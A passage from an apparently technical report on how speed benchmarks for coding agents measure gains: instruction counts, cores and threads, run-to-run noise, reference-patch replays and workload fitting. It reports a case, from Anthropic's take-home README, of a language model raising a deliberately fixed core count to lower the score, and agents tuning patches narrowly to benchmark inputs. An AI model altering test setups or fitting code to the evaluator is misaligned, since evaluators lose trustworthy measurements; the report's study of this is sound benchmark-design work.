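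Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, found that switching between instruction count and time can reverse a ranking of models. They tested three versions of CodeLlama 13B that the PIE team had trained on different data. The models optimized C++ programs, and the researchers calculated the average speedup by both measures, first on the problems' standard tests and then on their own tests, which they had designed to make slow code run for longer.

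| Training data | Standard tests, by count | Standard tests, by time | Demanding tests, by count | Demanding tests, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected high-quality pairs | 1.32 | 0.93 | 1.62 | 1.18 |
| Pairs labelled by performance | 1.98 | 1.13 | 1.99 | 1.29 |
| All pairs | 1.21 | 1.32 | 3.01 | 1.38 |

On the standard tests, the model trained on all pairs came last by instruction count and first by time. The model trained on selected pairs reduced the instruction count on average, but its programs took longer than the originals. On the demanding tests, the models ranked in the same order by both measures, but the first-placed model's speedup was about 50% higher than the runner-up's by instruction count and only 7% higher by time.

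The instruction count may not explain the whole reversal. Yang and colleagues report that running times varied by 12% on average between repeated runs, compared with 0.03% for instruction counts, and they give no margins of error for the average speedups. They think most of the variation came from reading and writing data. Such work probably takes up a larger share of the running time on small tests, which would make the times noisier and less closely tied to the count. The agreement on the demanding tests fits this explanation, but with only three models it could be a coincidence.

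Reporting both measures would at least reveal such disagreements. Sandmark, a set of benchmarks for the OCaml programming language, reports both. *Sandmark Nightly Service now reports Instructions Retired along with Time* explains that the count can show how many instructions a new compiler feature adds, but that people should read it together with the time because a processor can execute the same number of instructions at different speeds. Before publishing a ranking, the designer of a benchmark for coding agents could examine any program whose count dropped sharply without a matching drop in time.

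## Single-threaded and multi-threaded measurement

The formula that converts an instruction count into seconds applies to a program that keeps one core busy. Most computers have several cores, and a program that spreads its work over them can finish sooner without doing less work. How much this improves a benchmark score depends on what the benchmark measures and how many cores it provides.

### Threads, cores and two kinds of time

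A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs in order. A single-threaded program can use only one core at a time, while the operating system can run the threads of a multi-threaded program on several cores at once. If there are more threads than cores, the threads take turns running.

Cloud companies usually count virtual cores. Many physical cores can run two threads at once, and each thread then counts as a virtual core. Because the two threads share the core's circuits, they usually get less done than two threads with a core each, so four virtual cores may do less work than four physical ones.

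Wall-clock time is the time from the start to the end of a run. CPU time is the processor time the program uses, added up over all cores. On Linux and macOS, the `time` command reports wall-clock time as "real", and CPU time is the sum of "user" and "sys". A program that keeps four cores busy for 3 seconds has a wall-clock time of 3 seconds and a CPU time of 12 seconds.

CPU time can also be shorter than elapsed time, because waiting for a disk or a network uses almost no processor time. If a program spends 3 seconds downloading a photograph and 1 second shrinking it, the user waits 4 seconds, but the CPU time is only about 1 second. A faster download would barely improve the result on a benchmark that measured CPU time.

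### One program and two patches

Suppose a program takes 10 seconds on one core, and two agents each write a patch to make it faster. Patch A improves the algorithm and cuts the running time to 5 seconds, still on one core. Patch B keeps the algorithm but spreads 90% of the work over all available cores. The other 10% has to run in order on one core.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup from spreading work over cores. If p is the share of the single-core running time that the cores can divide among themselves, and N is the number of cores, then

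speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

For patch B, p is 0.9. The serial part takes 1 second on any machine, and the rest takes 9/N seconds if splitting the work adds no time.

| Cores | Patch A | Patch B | Speedup of B over the original | Faster patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 10 s | 1.00 | A |
| 2 | 5 s | 5.5 s | 1.82 | A |
| 4 | 5 s | 3.25 s | 3.08 | B |
| 8 | 5 s | 2.125 s | 4.71 | B |

B overtakes A at three cores, where it takes 4 seconds. But it always takes at least 1 second, so no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast as the original.

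A is better by CPU time on every machine, because it uses 5 seconds and B uses 10. B executes all the instructions of the original program, plus some to coordinate the threads. A executes fewer instructions than B, as long as A's instructions take about as many cycles on average as the original's.

B's CPU time may be even higher than 10 seconds. In some programs, idle threads repeatedly check for new work so they can start it quickly. On four cores, three threads would each use a second of CPU time this way while the fourth does the serial part. The CPU time would rise to 13 seconds, although the user wouldn't wait any longer.

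| Measure | Question it answers | Better patch on four cores |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | How long does someone wait for one job on this machine? | B |
| CPU time | How much processor capacity does one job use up? | A |
| Instruction count | How many instructions does one job execute, however long they take? | A |

Processor capacity matters most when jobs are queued. With patch A, a four-core server can run four jobs at once and finish 2,880 an hour. With patch B, each job uses 10 seconds of processor time, so the server can finish at most 1,440 an hour, even with every core busy.

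### Overhead and small workloads

Splitting work across cores takes coordination time. Suppose each extra core adds 0.2 seconds to patch B's running time. B is then fastest on seven cores, at about 3.5 seconds. With 19 or more cores it is slower than A again, and on 64 cores it takes 13.7 seconds, longer than the original program.

Agents sometimes misjudge this overhead. In one GSO run that Shetty and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to parallelize a NumPy function that counts pieces of text. Standard Python lets only one thread run Python code at a time, and starting separate processes to get around this limit takes time. The agent overlooked both problems and made the function slower. After several failures, it recommended keeping the original code.

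Threads can also slow each other down when they share data. Liu and colleagues report that an agent's multi-threaded version of PRESTO, an astronomy program in Accelerate Bench, ran more slowly on four threads until each thread had its own copy of the data.

How much a program speeds up with threads depends on the size of the workload. If patch B's serial second is fixed startup time and the user has ten times as much data, the original takes 91 seconds and B takes 12.25 seconds on eight cores, a speedup of 7.4 instead of 4.7. A benchmark with small inputs therefore tends to understate the benefit of parallel code.

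Some benchmark workloads are so small that threads can't help. One SWE-fficiency task times a NumPy calculation on three arrays, the largest of which holds 50 numbers. Starting a thread would probably take longer than the calculation. Ma and colleagues also start a new process for every timed repetition, so that agents can't gain by reusing answers stored in earlier ones. Each process begins with a single thread, so a patch that starts a group of threads on first use spends time starting them in every repetition.

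Accelerate Bench has larger workloads, but still much smaller than the originals. The supercomputing competitions behind its tasks typically use clusters of many machines for hours, so Liu and colleagues reduced the inputs and the number of steps to fit each task on one machine. A patch that does well there on four cores may stop getting faster with more cores long before it reaches the hundreds in a cluster.

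### GROMACS with one thread and with four

Accelerate Bench also contains a real example of a program that looks faster or slower than its baseline depending on the number of threads. In one run on GROMACS, a molecular simulator, the agent edited only a file of build and run settings. Liu and colleagues then ran the unchanged source code with four combinations of settings on four physical cores.

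The four versions differ in their number of threads and in their use of AVX2, a set of vector instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once. The baseline uses four threads and no vector instructions. All four versions gave correct results. The last column shows the running time multiplied by the number of threads, which is an upper limit on the CPU time.

| Vector instructions | Threads | Running time | Speedup over the baseline | Time × threads |
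|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 105.70 s | 0.289 | 106 s |
| Off | 4 | 30.72 s | 0.992 | 123 s |
| AVX2 | 1 | 43.31 s | 0.709 | 43 s |
| AVX2 | 4 | 14.51 s | 2.123 | 58 s |

AVX2 made GROMACS 2.4 times as fast on one thread and 2.1 times as fast on four. The speedup of 0.709 is below 1 because it compares AVX2 on one thread with a baseline on four. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that AVX2 slows the program down.

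The single-threaded AVX2 version also uses the least processor time. Accelerate Bench gives no credit to a program that is slower than its baseline, so this version would score zero. But on a busy server, where each core could run its own simulation, it might finish more than twice as many simulations an hour as the baseline.

Four threads made GROMACS 3.4 times as fast without AVX2 vector instructions, but only 3.0 times as fast with them. Amdahl's law gives a parallel share of about 95% without AVX2 and 89% with it. The share probably falls because vector instructions mostly speed up the calculations that the threads divide, so the serial part takes up more of the run time. Limits on how fast the cores can fetch data from memory may also contribute.

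The same thing would happen if someone combined patches A and B. If the better algorithm saves all 5 seconds in the part that can run in parallel, 1 second of serial work and 4 seconds of parallel work remain. On four cores, the combined version takes 2 seconds. It is faster than either patch alone, but threads now speed the program up by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3.08. Adding up the gains from two optimizations measured separately can therefore be misleading.

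### How much agents gained from parallel code

Parallelizing or vectorizing code was among the most successful changes that agents made in Accelerate Bench. Liu and colleagues classified the changes in 476 runs by five agents on an earlier version of the benchmark. Agents parallelized or vectorized code in 132 of these runs, on 22 of the 32 tasks. In 62.9% of those runs, the final program was correct and at least 1.25 times as fast as the baseline, the highest share for any kind of change. The share was 48.0% for runs in which agents changed the computation itself or reused earlier results.

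Part of this difference could arise because agents add threads mainly where a speedup is easy to get. The researchers therefore compared runs by the same model on the same task. Runs with parallelism or vectorization saved 8.9 percentage points more of the baseline's running time than runs without them, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 17.0. Runs that changed the computation had almost the same advantage, 8.0 points. Many runs contained several kinds of change, so neither figure isolates the effect of one technique.

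These figures also combine the effects of vector instructions and extra threads. Vector instructions work within a single core, so they would still help on a one-core machine, where extra threads would lose most of their benefit. If one agent relies more on threads and another more on vector instructions, their ranking could depend on the number of cores. The published categories don't separate the two techniques, so readers can't tell from them whether this happened.

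### More threads than cores

A program also needs a sensible number of threads. In a run on Palabos, a program that simulates fluids, an agent used OpenMP, a common tool for splitting loops among threads. OpenMP uses a default number of threads unless the programmer or user sets one. The program took 11 minutes with the default number and 1.5 seconds with four threads, which is about 440 times faster.

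The task allows four cores, but the default was based on all 192 processors that the host machine reports (two chips with 48 cores each, and two threads per core). A container can limit a program's processor time without hiding the machine's other cores, so a program that checks the number of cores may get the wrong count.

The large slowdown probably comes from threads waiting for each other. At the end of each loop divided among threads, OpenMP normally makes every thread wait for the slowest one, and a fluid simulation repeats such loops many times. Threads that keep checking whether the others have finished can take up processor time that the unfinished threads need. Having 48 threads per core doesn't explain such a large slowdown by itself, because the total amount of work stays about the same.

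The agent's parallel code was good, but one missing setting would have made it look terrible. The environment was partly at fault, because the default would have worked on an ordinary four-core computer. A benchmark designer can avoid the problem by assigning the container to particular cores, because many programs then count only those cores. Version 1.1 of Accelerate Bench does this when it scores the final programs.

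### Baselines that already use several threads

An agent may start from a program that uses several cores even though its source code never mentions threads. NumPy, for example, passes large matrix multiplications to a separate numerical library, and common versions of that library use all available cores. The baseline's running time then also depends on the number of cores.

Suppose 6 of the original program's 10 seconds are spent in such a library. On four cores this part takes 1.5 seconds, so the original now takes 5.5 seconds. Patch B still takes 3.25 seconds, but its speedup falls from 3.08 to 1.69. If patch A replaces the library call with its own single-threaded code, it still takes 5 seconds, a speedup of 1.1. On eight cores the original takes 4.75 seconds, so patch A makes the program slower.

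The speed of the reference patch can depend on the number of cores in the same way. In one GSO task, the human developers moved NumPy's vector products into a numerical library. If that library uses several threads for long vectors, the speed an agent has to match will vary with the machine.

To compare single-threaded performance, an evaluator can limit the library to one thread, usually with a setting such as `OMP_NUM_THREADS`. The evaluator should check that the setting works, because different libraries read different settings. In one Accelerate Bench run, the linear-algebra library ignored the setting meant to control its threads. A program can also run too many threads. If it calls the library from four threads and the library starts four threads for each call, 16 threads compete for four cores.

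The limit has to be the same for the baseline and the patch. If the evaluator timed the original with one thread and the agent's version with four, an agent could cut the measured time from 10 seconds to 5.5 without improving any code. Liu and colleagues checked for such easy gains when they tested standard settings on the unmodified programs. Where the task permitted it, one configuration used one thread or process per core. It was never more than 2% faster than the best simpler configuration, so the baselines apparently had no idle cores that a simple setting could use.

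### How many cores benchmarks provide

Four of the speed benchmarks described earlier run on four to 64 cores. SWE-fficiency's virtual cores all belong to different physical cores, and Accelerate Bench allows more than four cores on only two tasks, a tensor calculation and a simulator of quantum circuits. The two invented patches, with no overhead and every virtual core counted as a full one, would compare as follows:

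| Benchmark | Cores | Patch A | Patch B | Speed of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 4 | 5 s | 3.25 s | 1.54 |
| SWE-Perf | 5 | 5 s | 2.8 s | 1.79 |
| Accelerate Bench, two largest tasks | 8 | 5 s | 2.125 s | 2.35 |
| GSO, if one task gets the whole machine | 64 | 5 s | 1.14 s | 4.38 |

B would win on all four benchmarks, so the results wouldn't show that A is better on a machine with one or two cores. B's lead also varies widely, so speedups from different benchmarks can't be compared unless each report gives the number of cores.

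The result still depends on the number of cores when each patch is compared with a human reference. If A is the reference patch and B is the agent's, the speedup ratio is 0.91 on two cores and 1.54 on four. Under GSO's threshold of 0.95, the agent fails on two cores and succeeds on four.

Shetty and colleagues compared results across machines with 16, 32 and 64 cores. The raw speedups differed considerably, but agents solved the same share of tasks as long as each task had enough resources. This is reassuring for large machines but is weak evidence about small ones. B beats A on all three machines, so this test would have missed the reversal between two and four cores.

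Agents often have to find out for themselves how many cores the final timing will use. The prompts for GSO and SWE-fficiency include the code to speed up but don't mention cores. SWE-fficiency gives the agent the same number of virtual cores during its work as during the final timing, so an agent that tests a parallel version sees a realistic result. In their paper, Liu and colleagues list the number of cores for every task but don't say whether agents are told.

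Missing parallelism can even be the flaw an agent is supposed to find. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives agents inefficient programs, and one of its four families of flaws includes work that should run on several threads but doesn't. Agents get a written task and the code, and have to measure how the program behaves on the hardware. Cui and colleagues warn that each speedup holds only for a particular workload, machine and set of software tools.

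An agent that doesn't know the number of cores can't make an informed choice between patches A and B. A benchmark designer could state the number, which is fair if users have similar machines. For a library that people run on everything from laptops to large servers, the designer could time each patch on 1, 4 and 16 cores and publish all three results. This would take more computing time and wouldn't produce a single ranking, but it would show users which patch suits their machine.

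### A test in which only one core counts

Anthropic tests applicants for performance engineering jobs with a programming exercise. Applicants have to speed up a small program on a simulated processor, and the simulator counts the clock cycles, so the score doesn't depend on the applicant's computer or on what else is running on it.

Anthropic later published a version of the exercise as its *Original Performance Take-Home*. The simulator supports several cores, but Anthropic intentionally set the number to one in this version. According to the README, some submissions were invalid because a language model had changed the test setup to make the problem easier.

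In an example from the README, a model spreads the work over several cores because the simulator supports them, but gets no speedup. It then finds that the number of cores is set to one, treats this as a fault and raises the number. The cycle count falls only because the program now runs on a more powerful simulated machine.

The same steps can be good engineering elsewhere. The Palabos program had a bad thread setting that someone needed to notice and correct, and an agent that finds idle cores on a real server should usually try to use them. But in Anthropic's exercise, the number of cores is part of the problem's definition. An agent can't reliably tell these situations apart from the code alone, so the task has to state which settings it may change.

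An agent can change the setup even if written rules forbid it. In its README, Anthropic recommends telling agents to leave the test folder alone and asks people to confirm that the folder is unchanged before they submit a result. A benchmark designer can go further by testing the finished program in a separate copy of the environment, as Terminal-Bench does.

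## Whether a speedup repeats across runs and machines

Suppose an agent's patch cuts a program's running time from 10 seconds to 8, a speedup of 1.25. Someone could check this result in three ways. They could time the same patch again on the same machine, which might give 1.24 or 1.27. They could time it on a computer with a different processor, where the speedup might be 1.05 or 1.6. Or they could have the agent redo the task from the beginning. It would probably write a different patch, which might make the program three times as fast or no faster.

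### Adding up the variation

The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. Suppose a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1 point when the evaluator times the same programs again, 2 points from one type of machine to another, and 4 points between attempts by the same agent. If the three sources are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

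1² + 2² + 4² = 21, and √21 ≈ 4.6 points

Timing every program 100 times would cut the timing variance from 1 to 0.01 but lower the total standard deviation only from 4.6 to 4.5 points. Averaging four attempts by the agent on one machine would lower the standard deviation to 2.9 points. An evaluator who reports a margin of one point based only on repeated timings leaves out 95% of the variance.

When an evaluator compares two agents on the same machine, the choice of machine matters mainly if the agents' patches respond differently to the hardware. For example, one patch may rely on vector instructions and the other on keeping data in the cache.

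*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured two of these sources on a single task. Agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and the score measured prediction quality rather than speed (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). Rerunning a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002. Scores from repeated runs of the same agent had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, more than 50 times as much. The six agent-model pairings had average scores within 0.0095 of each other, so comparisons based on three runs each put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

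Agents vary this much because small differences early in an attempt grow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies. This happened even with the model's temperature set to zero, which should make it always choose the most likely next word. At that setting, one agent's score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% over ten runs. Rounding differences on the computers that run the model can change which word it chooses.

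### Replaying 740 reference patches

A speed benchmark also depends on its reference patches. If the human developer's patch is faster on one machine but not on another, the agent's target depends on the machine. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with all 740 reference patches from GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency.

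Every patch ran three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for 12 replays per patch. The machines had Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. All had 64 virtual cores and 256 GB of memory, so the main difference was the processor. The GSO and SWE-fficiency teams had used the oldest type.

For each replay, the researchers checked whether the reference patch was faster than the baseline. They also applied the rule by which the benchmark's designers had originally admitted the task:

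- **GSO:** Every performance test for the task must give correct results and run at least 1.2 times as fast with the patch. For tasks with few tests, 1.1 times is enough.
- **SWE-Perf:** Every selected unit test must pass before and after the patch. After 20 timings and the removal of outliers, a statistical test must support a gain of more than 5%.
- **SWE-fficiency:** The workload and correctness tests must run successfully, and the average time saved must be more than twice the standard deviation of the patched program's running times.

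| Benchmark | Tasks | Ran in all 12 replays | Faster than the baseline in all 12 | Met its own rule in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 98 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 138 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Only six tasks failed to run properly. The causes included missing software or data and, in one GSO task, a processor instruction that not every machine supports.

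GSO's drop from 91 to 39 tasks looks worse than it is. On the 52 tasks that account for it, the reference patch was faster every time but missed the required margin at least once. For example, a patch that makes one test 1.25 times as fast on an older processor and 1.18 times as fast on a newer one breaks GSO's rule, even though it speeds up the test on both. With several tests per task and 12 replays, a patch has many chances to miss the margin.

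Whether a patch passes SWE-fficiency's rule also depends on how noisy the machine is. Suppose a patch cuts the average running time from 10 seconds to 9.5. If the patched program's times have a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the saving has to exceed 0.4 seconds, so the patch passes. If the standard deviation is 0.3 seconds, the saving has to exceed 0.6 seconds, so the same patch fails.

An agent may pass without speeding up the program if the reference patch speeds it up only slightly. If the reference patch's speedup falls from 1.25 on one machine to 1.05 on another, the unmodified program's speedup ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.952. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent that submitted no change would fail on the first machine and pass on the second.

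Shetty and colleagues describe GSO's score as independent of the machine because it compares the agent's patch with the human one on the same hardware, which removes any effect the hardware has on both patches equally. They checked this by varying the number of cores. Chen and colleagues varied the type of processor, and that change can help one optimization more than another.

However, the replay study doesn't show how often a new processor would change the ranking of agents. The researchers replayed only the reference patches, and their separate rescoring of public leaderboards used results others had already measured. To find out, someone would have to time the agents' patches on all four machines.

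### Small effects and ordinary noise

Chen and colleagues found that SWE-Perf did far worse than the other two benchmarks even though its timing was less noisy. They calculated how much each reference patch changed the running time and how much that change varied over the 12 replays.

| Benchmark | Median change in running time | Median standard deviation over the replays | Noise divided by effect |
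|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | −54.20% | 3.81 points | 0.07 |
| SWE-Perf | −0.03% | 1.41 points | 43.23 |
| SWE-fficiency | −56.04% | 2.41 points | 0.04 |

SWE-Perf's results varied least, but its speedups were tiny. On a program that takes 10 seconds, the median SWE-fficiency patch would save 5.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 seconds. The median SWE-Perf patch would save 0.003 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.14 seconds, so a slight disturbance can make it look slower than the original code.

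SWE-Perf's figure is not fully comparable with the other two. It comes from the benchmark's own score, which already allows for noise, while the others are plain changes in running time. The raw gains from SWE-Perf's patches are probably larger than 0.03%. But a benchmark has to distinguish a gain from noise before counting it, and it can't do so reliably on most of these tasks.

The likely cause is the choice of workload. SWE-Perf's unit tests take only 0.28 seconds on average, so a 5% gain is just 14 milliseconds. Selecting patches by their measured gain may have made the problem worse. If a designer times many patches that have no real effect and keeps those that appear to gain more than 5%, some will pass by chance, and their gains will disappear when someone measures them again.

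Repeating a test on one machine reduces noise but does not remove measurement bias, an error that pushes every result in the same direction. Suppose a patch by chance shifts a loop in memory so that the loop fits one processor's cache better. A thousand timings on that processor would measure the speedup very precisely, but the speedup might disappear on another processor model.

Computer scientists were discussing such problems long before coding agents existed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Mytkowicz, Diwan, Hauswirth and Sweeney among the background to their study, and its title sums up the danger: *Producing wrong data without doing anything obviously wrong!*

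### How strict the replay test is

Chen and colleagues count a task as valid only if it passes all 12 replays, and acknowledge that this may exclude usable tasks. If the replays were independent, a task whose patch had a 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. If 10 passes were enough, that task would qualify 98% of the time, while a task whose patch had a 50% chance of passing each replay would qualify only 2% of the time. The looser rule would allow for an occasional bad measurement and still exclude unreliable tasks.

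The study doesn't report how many tasks would pass a looser rule, but its other results limit the possible number for SWE-Perf. The benchmark requires a gain of more than 5%, and on 101 of the 138 tasks that ran, the median change over the replays was within five percentage points of zero. Even if a task only had to meet the requirement in its median replay, at most 37 of the 140 tasks could qualify, so the strictness of the rule doesn't explain most of SWE-Perf's losses.

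A looser rule could make a large difference for GSO, because most of the lost tasks were faster in every replay. Counting the tasks that pass all three rounds on one type of machine but fail on another would also help. Those failures would suggest that the processor is responsible, while failures scattered across all four machines would suggest noise. Chen and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check this.

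### When steady timings are mistaken for a reliable ranking

SWE-fficiency timed the same set of patches from three agents three times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches scored 0.04761, 0.04796 and 0.04779, where 1 means matching the human developers. The paper reports variance below 0.5% and concludes that measurement noise "does not affect the relative ranking" of the agents.

Part of this steadiness comes from the size of the benchmark. If the results on 498 tasks each varied independently by 3%, their plain average would vary by only 3%/√498, or about 0.13%, so the average can be steady even when many individual results are not.

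The test also covers only one of the three sources of variation. Ma and colleagues timed everything on one type of machine, and each agent attempted each task once. The result shows that these particular patches would score about the same if timed again, but not that the agents would write equally good patches next time. It therefore can't establish that a difference in rank reflects a difference in ability.

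Ma and colleagues defend the single attempt by arguing that human developers also submit one version of a change, and that an agent can try several ideas within one attempt. This is a good reason to score agents on what they achieve in one attempt, but estimating how well an agent usually does in one attempt still takes several attempts.

In Accelerate Bench, Liu and colleagues ran two agents three times on all 32 tasks, then judged the finished programs twice more without rerunning the agents.

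| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Programs judged again | 96 | 77 |
| Median variation in a program's speedup | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Standard deviation of the score, same programs judged again | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation of the score, agent run again | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |

Differences between repeated judgments of the same programs account for about a third of the variance between runs for GPT-6 Astra (1.45²/2.48²) and about an eighth for Hy4-Preview. With three runs per agent, these shares are very uncertain. Some of the differences come from the correctness checks, which a few programs passed in one judgment and failed in the other. If a program that saves 60% of the running time fails a check, the benchmark score falls by 60/32, or almost 2 points.

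If two agents' scores each have a standard deviation of s points and their true averages differ by d points, a common approximation is that each agent needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In the Accelerate Bench ranking, GPT-6.1 Sol leads GPT-6 Astra by 2 points, 49.2% to 47.2%. If both agents' scores varied as much as GPT-6 Astra's, detecting a true difference of that size would take about 25 runs each. If they varied as much as Hy4-Preview's, it would take about 78. A run consists of 32 tasks with up to eight hours for each, so few evaluators could do that many. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reached similar numbers for their prediction task, 39 to 113 runs per agent.

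The published order of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol could easily be wrong. Astra's 47.2% comes from its first run, and its average over three runs was 50.6%, higher than Sol's only result. Liu and colleagues scored all the programs in the published ranking on one machine, so the change of machine may explain part of the difference.

Large gaps between agents take far fewer runs to confirm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4%, 18 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol. That gap is several times the variation between runs for either of the two agents that Liu and colleagues tested repeatedly. On an earlier version of the benchmark, they ran eight agents three times each. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents in the middle changed places. On individual tasks, though, the share of running time that an agent saved varied by 7 to 13 points between rounds, so a single task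 is weak evidence of which agent is better.

### New attempts and new tasks

More attempts at the same tasks can't show whether an agent would keep its lead on other tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) separates uncertainty about scores on the same problems from uncertainty about scores on new ones, using the results of 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Treating these as 495 independent results per model gave a margin of error that was typically about half as wide as it should have been for predicting scores on new problems, because five attempts at one problem reveal less than one attempt at each of five problems. The same margin was about twice as wide as necessary for predicting scores on the same 99 problems.

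These were pass-or-fail problems, but the distinction also applies to speed. Liu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from the choice of tasks by repeatedly drawing 32 tasks at random from their 32, with repeats allowed. In 64 of the 120 pairs of agents, one agent had a clear lead under this resampling. Below the two Claude models at the top, no agent had a clear lead over the next one in the ranking. The calculation leaves out variation between runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

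### Memory and processor limits

The machine can also affect a score before anyone times the finished program, because the agent needs memory and processor time while it works. Anthropic discovered this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of errors in the computing environment, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

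The difference came from how strictly Anthropic and the official leaderboard enforced the same limits. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a maximum at which the system stops it. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends, so even a brief peak in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard used a service that tolerates short peaks.

This led Anthropic's engineers to run the experiment with six resource settings mentioned earlier. The effect had two phases:

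| Setting | Attempts that failed because of the environment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times the recommended resources | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limits | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to three times the recommended amount made the environment more reliable but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising them further reduced environment errors by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. The extra memory made the benchmark easier by letting the agent use methods that were impossible before, such as running demanding tests.

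The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic's engineers ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Scores also seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but the engineers didn't measure this systematically.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify the guaranteed amount and the maximum separately, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Until evaluators document and match their settings, it advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points. This threshold is a rule of thumb from Anthropic's own tests, mostly on its own models, and a benchmark with more demanding tasks might need a larger one.

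Terminal-Bench adopted this method for version 4.0. Its maintainers ran the tasks with far more resources than needed and then chose limits that don't affect the score. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, and agents hit fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

A speed benchmark can use this solution only while the agent is working, when extra memory and time are harmless. The final timing needs fixed resources, because the number of cores can determine which patch is faster. The benchmark's designer therefore has to set separate limits for the agent's work and the final timing, and tell the agent both.

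### Checks for a timing claim

How much an evaluator has to repeat depends on the claim:

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| This patch makes the program faster on this machine | The timing of both versions |
| This patch makes it faster on other computers too | The timing, on several types of processor |
| This agent writes faster programs than that one on these tasks | Both agents' attempts, from the beginning |
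| This agent is better at this kind of work | The comparison, on new tasks |

For a claim about one machine, the simplest check is to time the unmodified program against itself. The speedup should be 1, and any difference from 1 is measurement error. When Liu and colleagues did this for their 32 tasks, the median was 0.999, but the results ranged from 0.923 to 1.017. If a single measurement can make an unchanged program look almost 8% slower, a single measured gain of 5% is weak evidence.

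The evaluator should also alternate between timing the original and timing the patch. Suppose a machine slows down by 5% halfway through a test because another job starts. If the evaluator times the original ten times and then the patch ten times, the patch looks 5% slower than it is. Alternating makes the slowdown affect both about equally. Liu and colleagues time their programs this way.

Before using a reference patch as a target, a designer should replay it on every type of machine that evaluators are likely to use, and keep the task only if the gain is well above the noise on each. Chen and colleagues recommend workloads that put enough strain on the code. For SWE-Perf, this could mean larger inputs, since a 5% gain is much easier to detect on a test that runs for 30 seconds than on one that runs for 0.28 seconds.

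A report that makes a claim about agents should give the number of attempts and the variation between them, separately from the variation in timing. It should also name the processor and state the limits on cores, memory and time. If the evaluator also publishes the finished patches, others can time them on new processors without paying to run the agents again.

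## Faster programs and programs fitted to the benchmark

A speedup that repeats on every run and every machine can still be useless if it depends on something that is true only in the benchmark. Suppose an online shop makes thumbnails from photographs that all arrive at 4,000 × 3,000 pixels. One programmer writes a fast loop for exactly this size and keeps the old loop for everything else. This is specialization, because the program is faster by using a fact about the shop's work. Another programmer notices that the benchmark always uses the same 20 photographs and stores their finished thumbnails inside the program. That program is fitted to the evaluator, since its speed depends on which photographs are in the test. It would look much faster than the specialized program but wouldn't help the shop.

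Developers routinely specialize programs for the inputs they expect. The standard example is profile-guided optimization. A developer runs the program on typical inputs, records which parts run most often, and has the compiler rebuild the program to favour those parts. The new version still gives correct results on unusual inputs, though it may handle them more slowly.

The code alone may not show whether a program is specialized for its task or fitted to the benchmark. The same fast loop that is good engineering for the shop is fitted to the benchmark if the benchmark's photographs measure 4,000 × 3,000 pixels only because the designer took them all with one camera.

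### What a visible workload permits

In SWE-fficiency, the agent's task is to make a visible workload script run faster by editing the library it uses. The prompt doesn't specify whether the library must also become faster on other inputs, so an agent that writes a fast path for the one array shape in the script has followed the prompt.

GSO's prompt is clearer. In it, Shetty and colleagues warn agents not to tune only to the visible inputs and ask for general improvements "for the usage scenario shown". These instructions rule out stored answers, but the agent still has to guess how broad the scenario is. For example, if the test sorts a table of whole numbers, the scenario might or might not include tables of text.

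Ma and colleagues found that agents on SWE-fficiency often relied on narrow properties of the workload, such as the shape or data type of an array, and that the resulting speedups would be lost if the inputs changed slightly. In one task from pandas, a library for data tables, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for columns without missing values and made the workload 2.3 times as fast. The human developer removed a slow conversion for columns with missing values too, and made it 20.5 times as fast. The model's shortcut is a legitimate but narrow specialization, since many pandas users have complete columns. Other patches changed the library's behavior for unrelated programs. Ma and colleagues don't say how common either kind of patch was.

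Ma and colleagues allow an agent to tune code to the size or data type of the input, because human developers often do the same. They reject patches that check whether the benchmark is timing them. They tested this second rule on the human reference patches, and it rejected none of them. This was a sensible check, because a rule that rejects code the maintainers accepted is probably too strict. Each timed repetition also starts in a new process, so a program can reuse a stored result only within that repetition.

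### The PERFOPT-Bench audit

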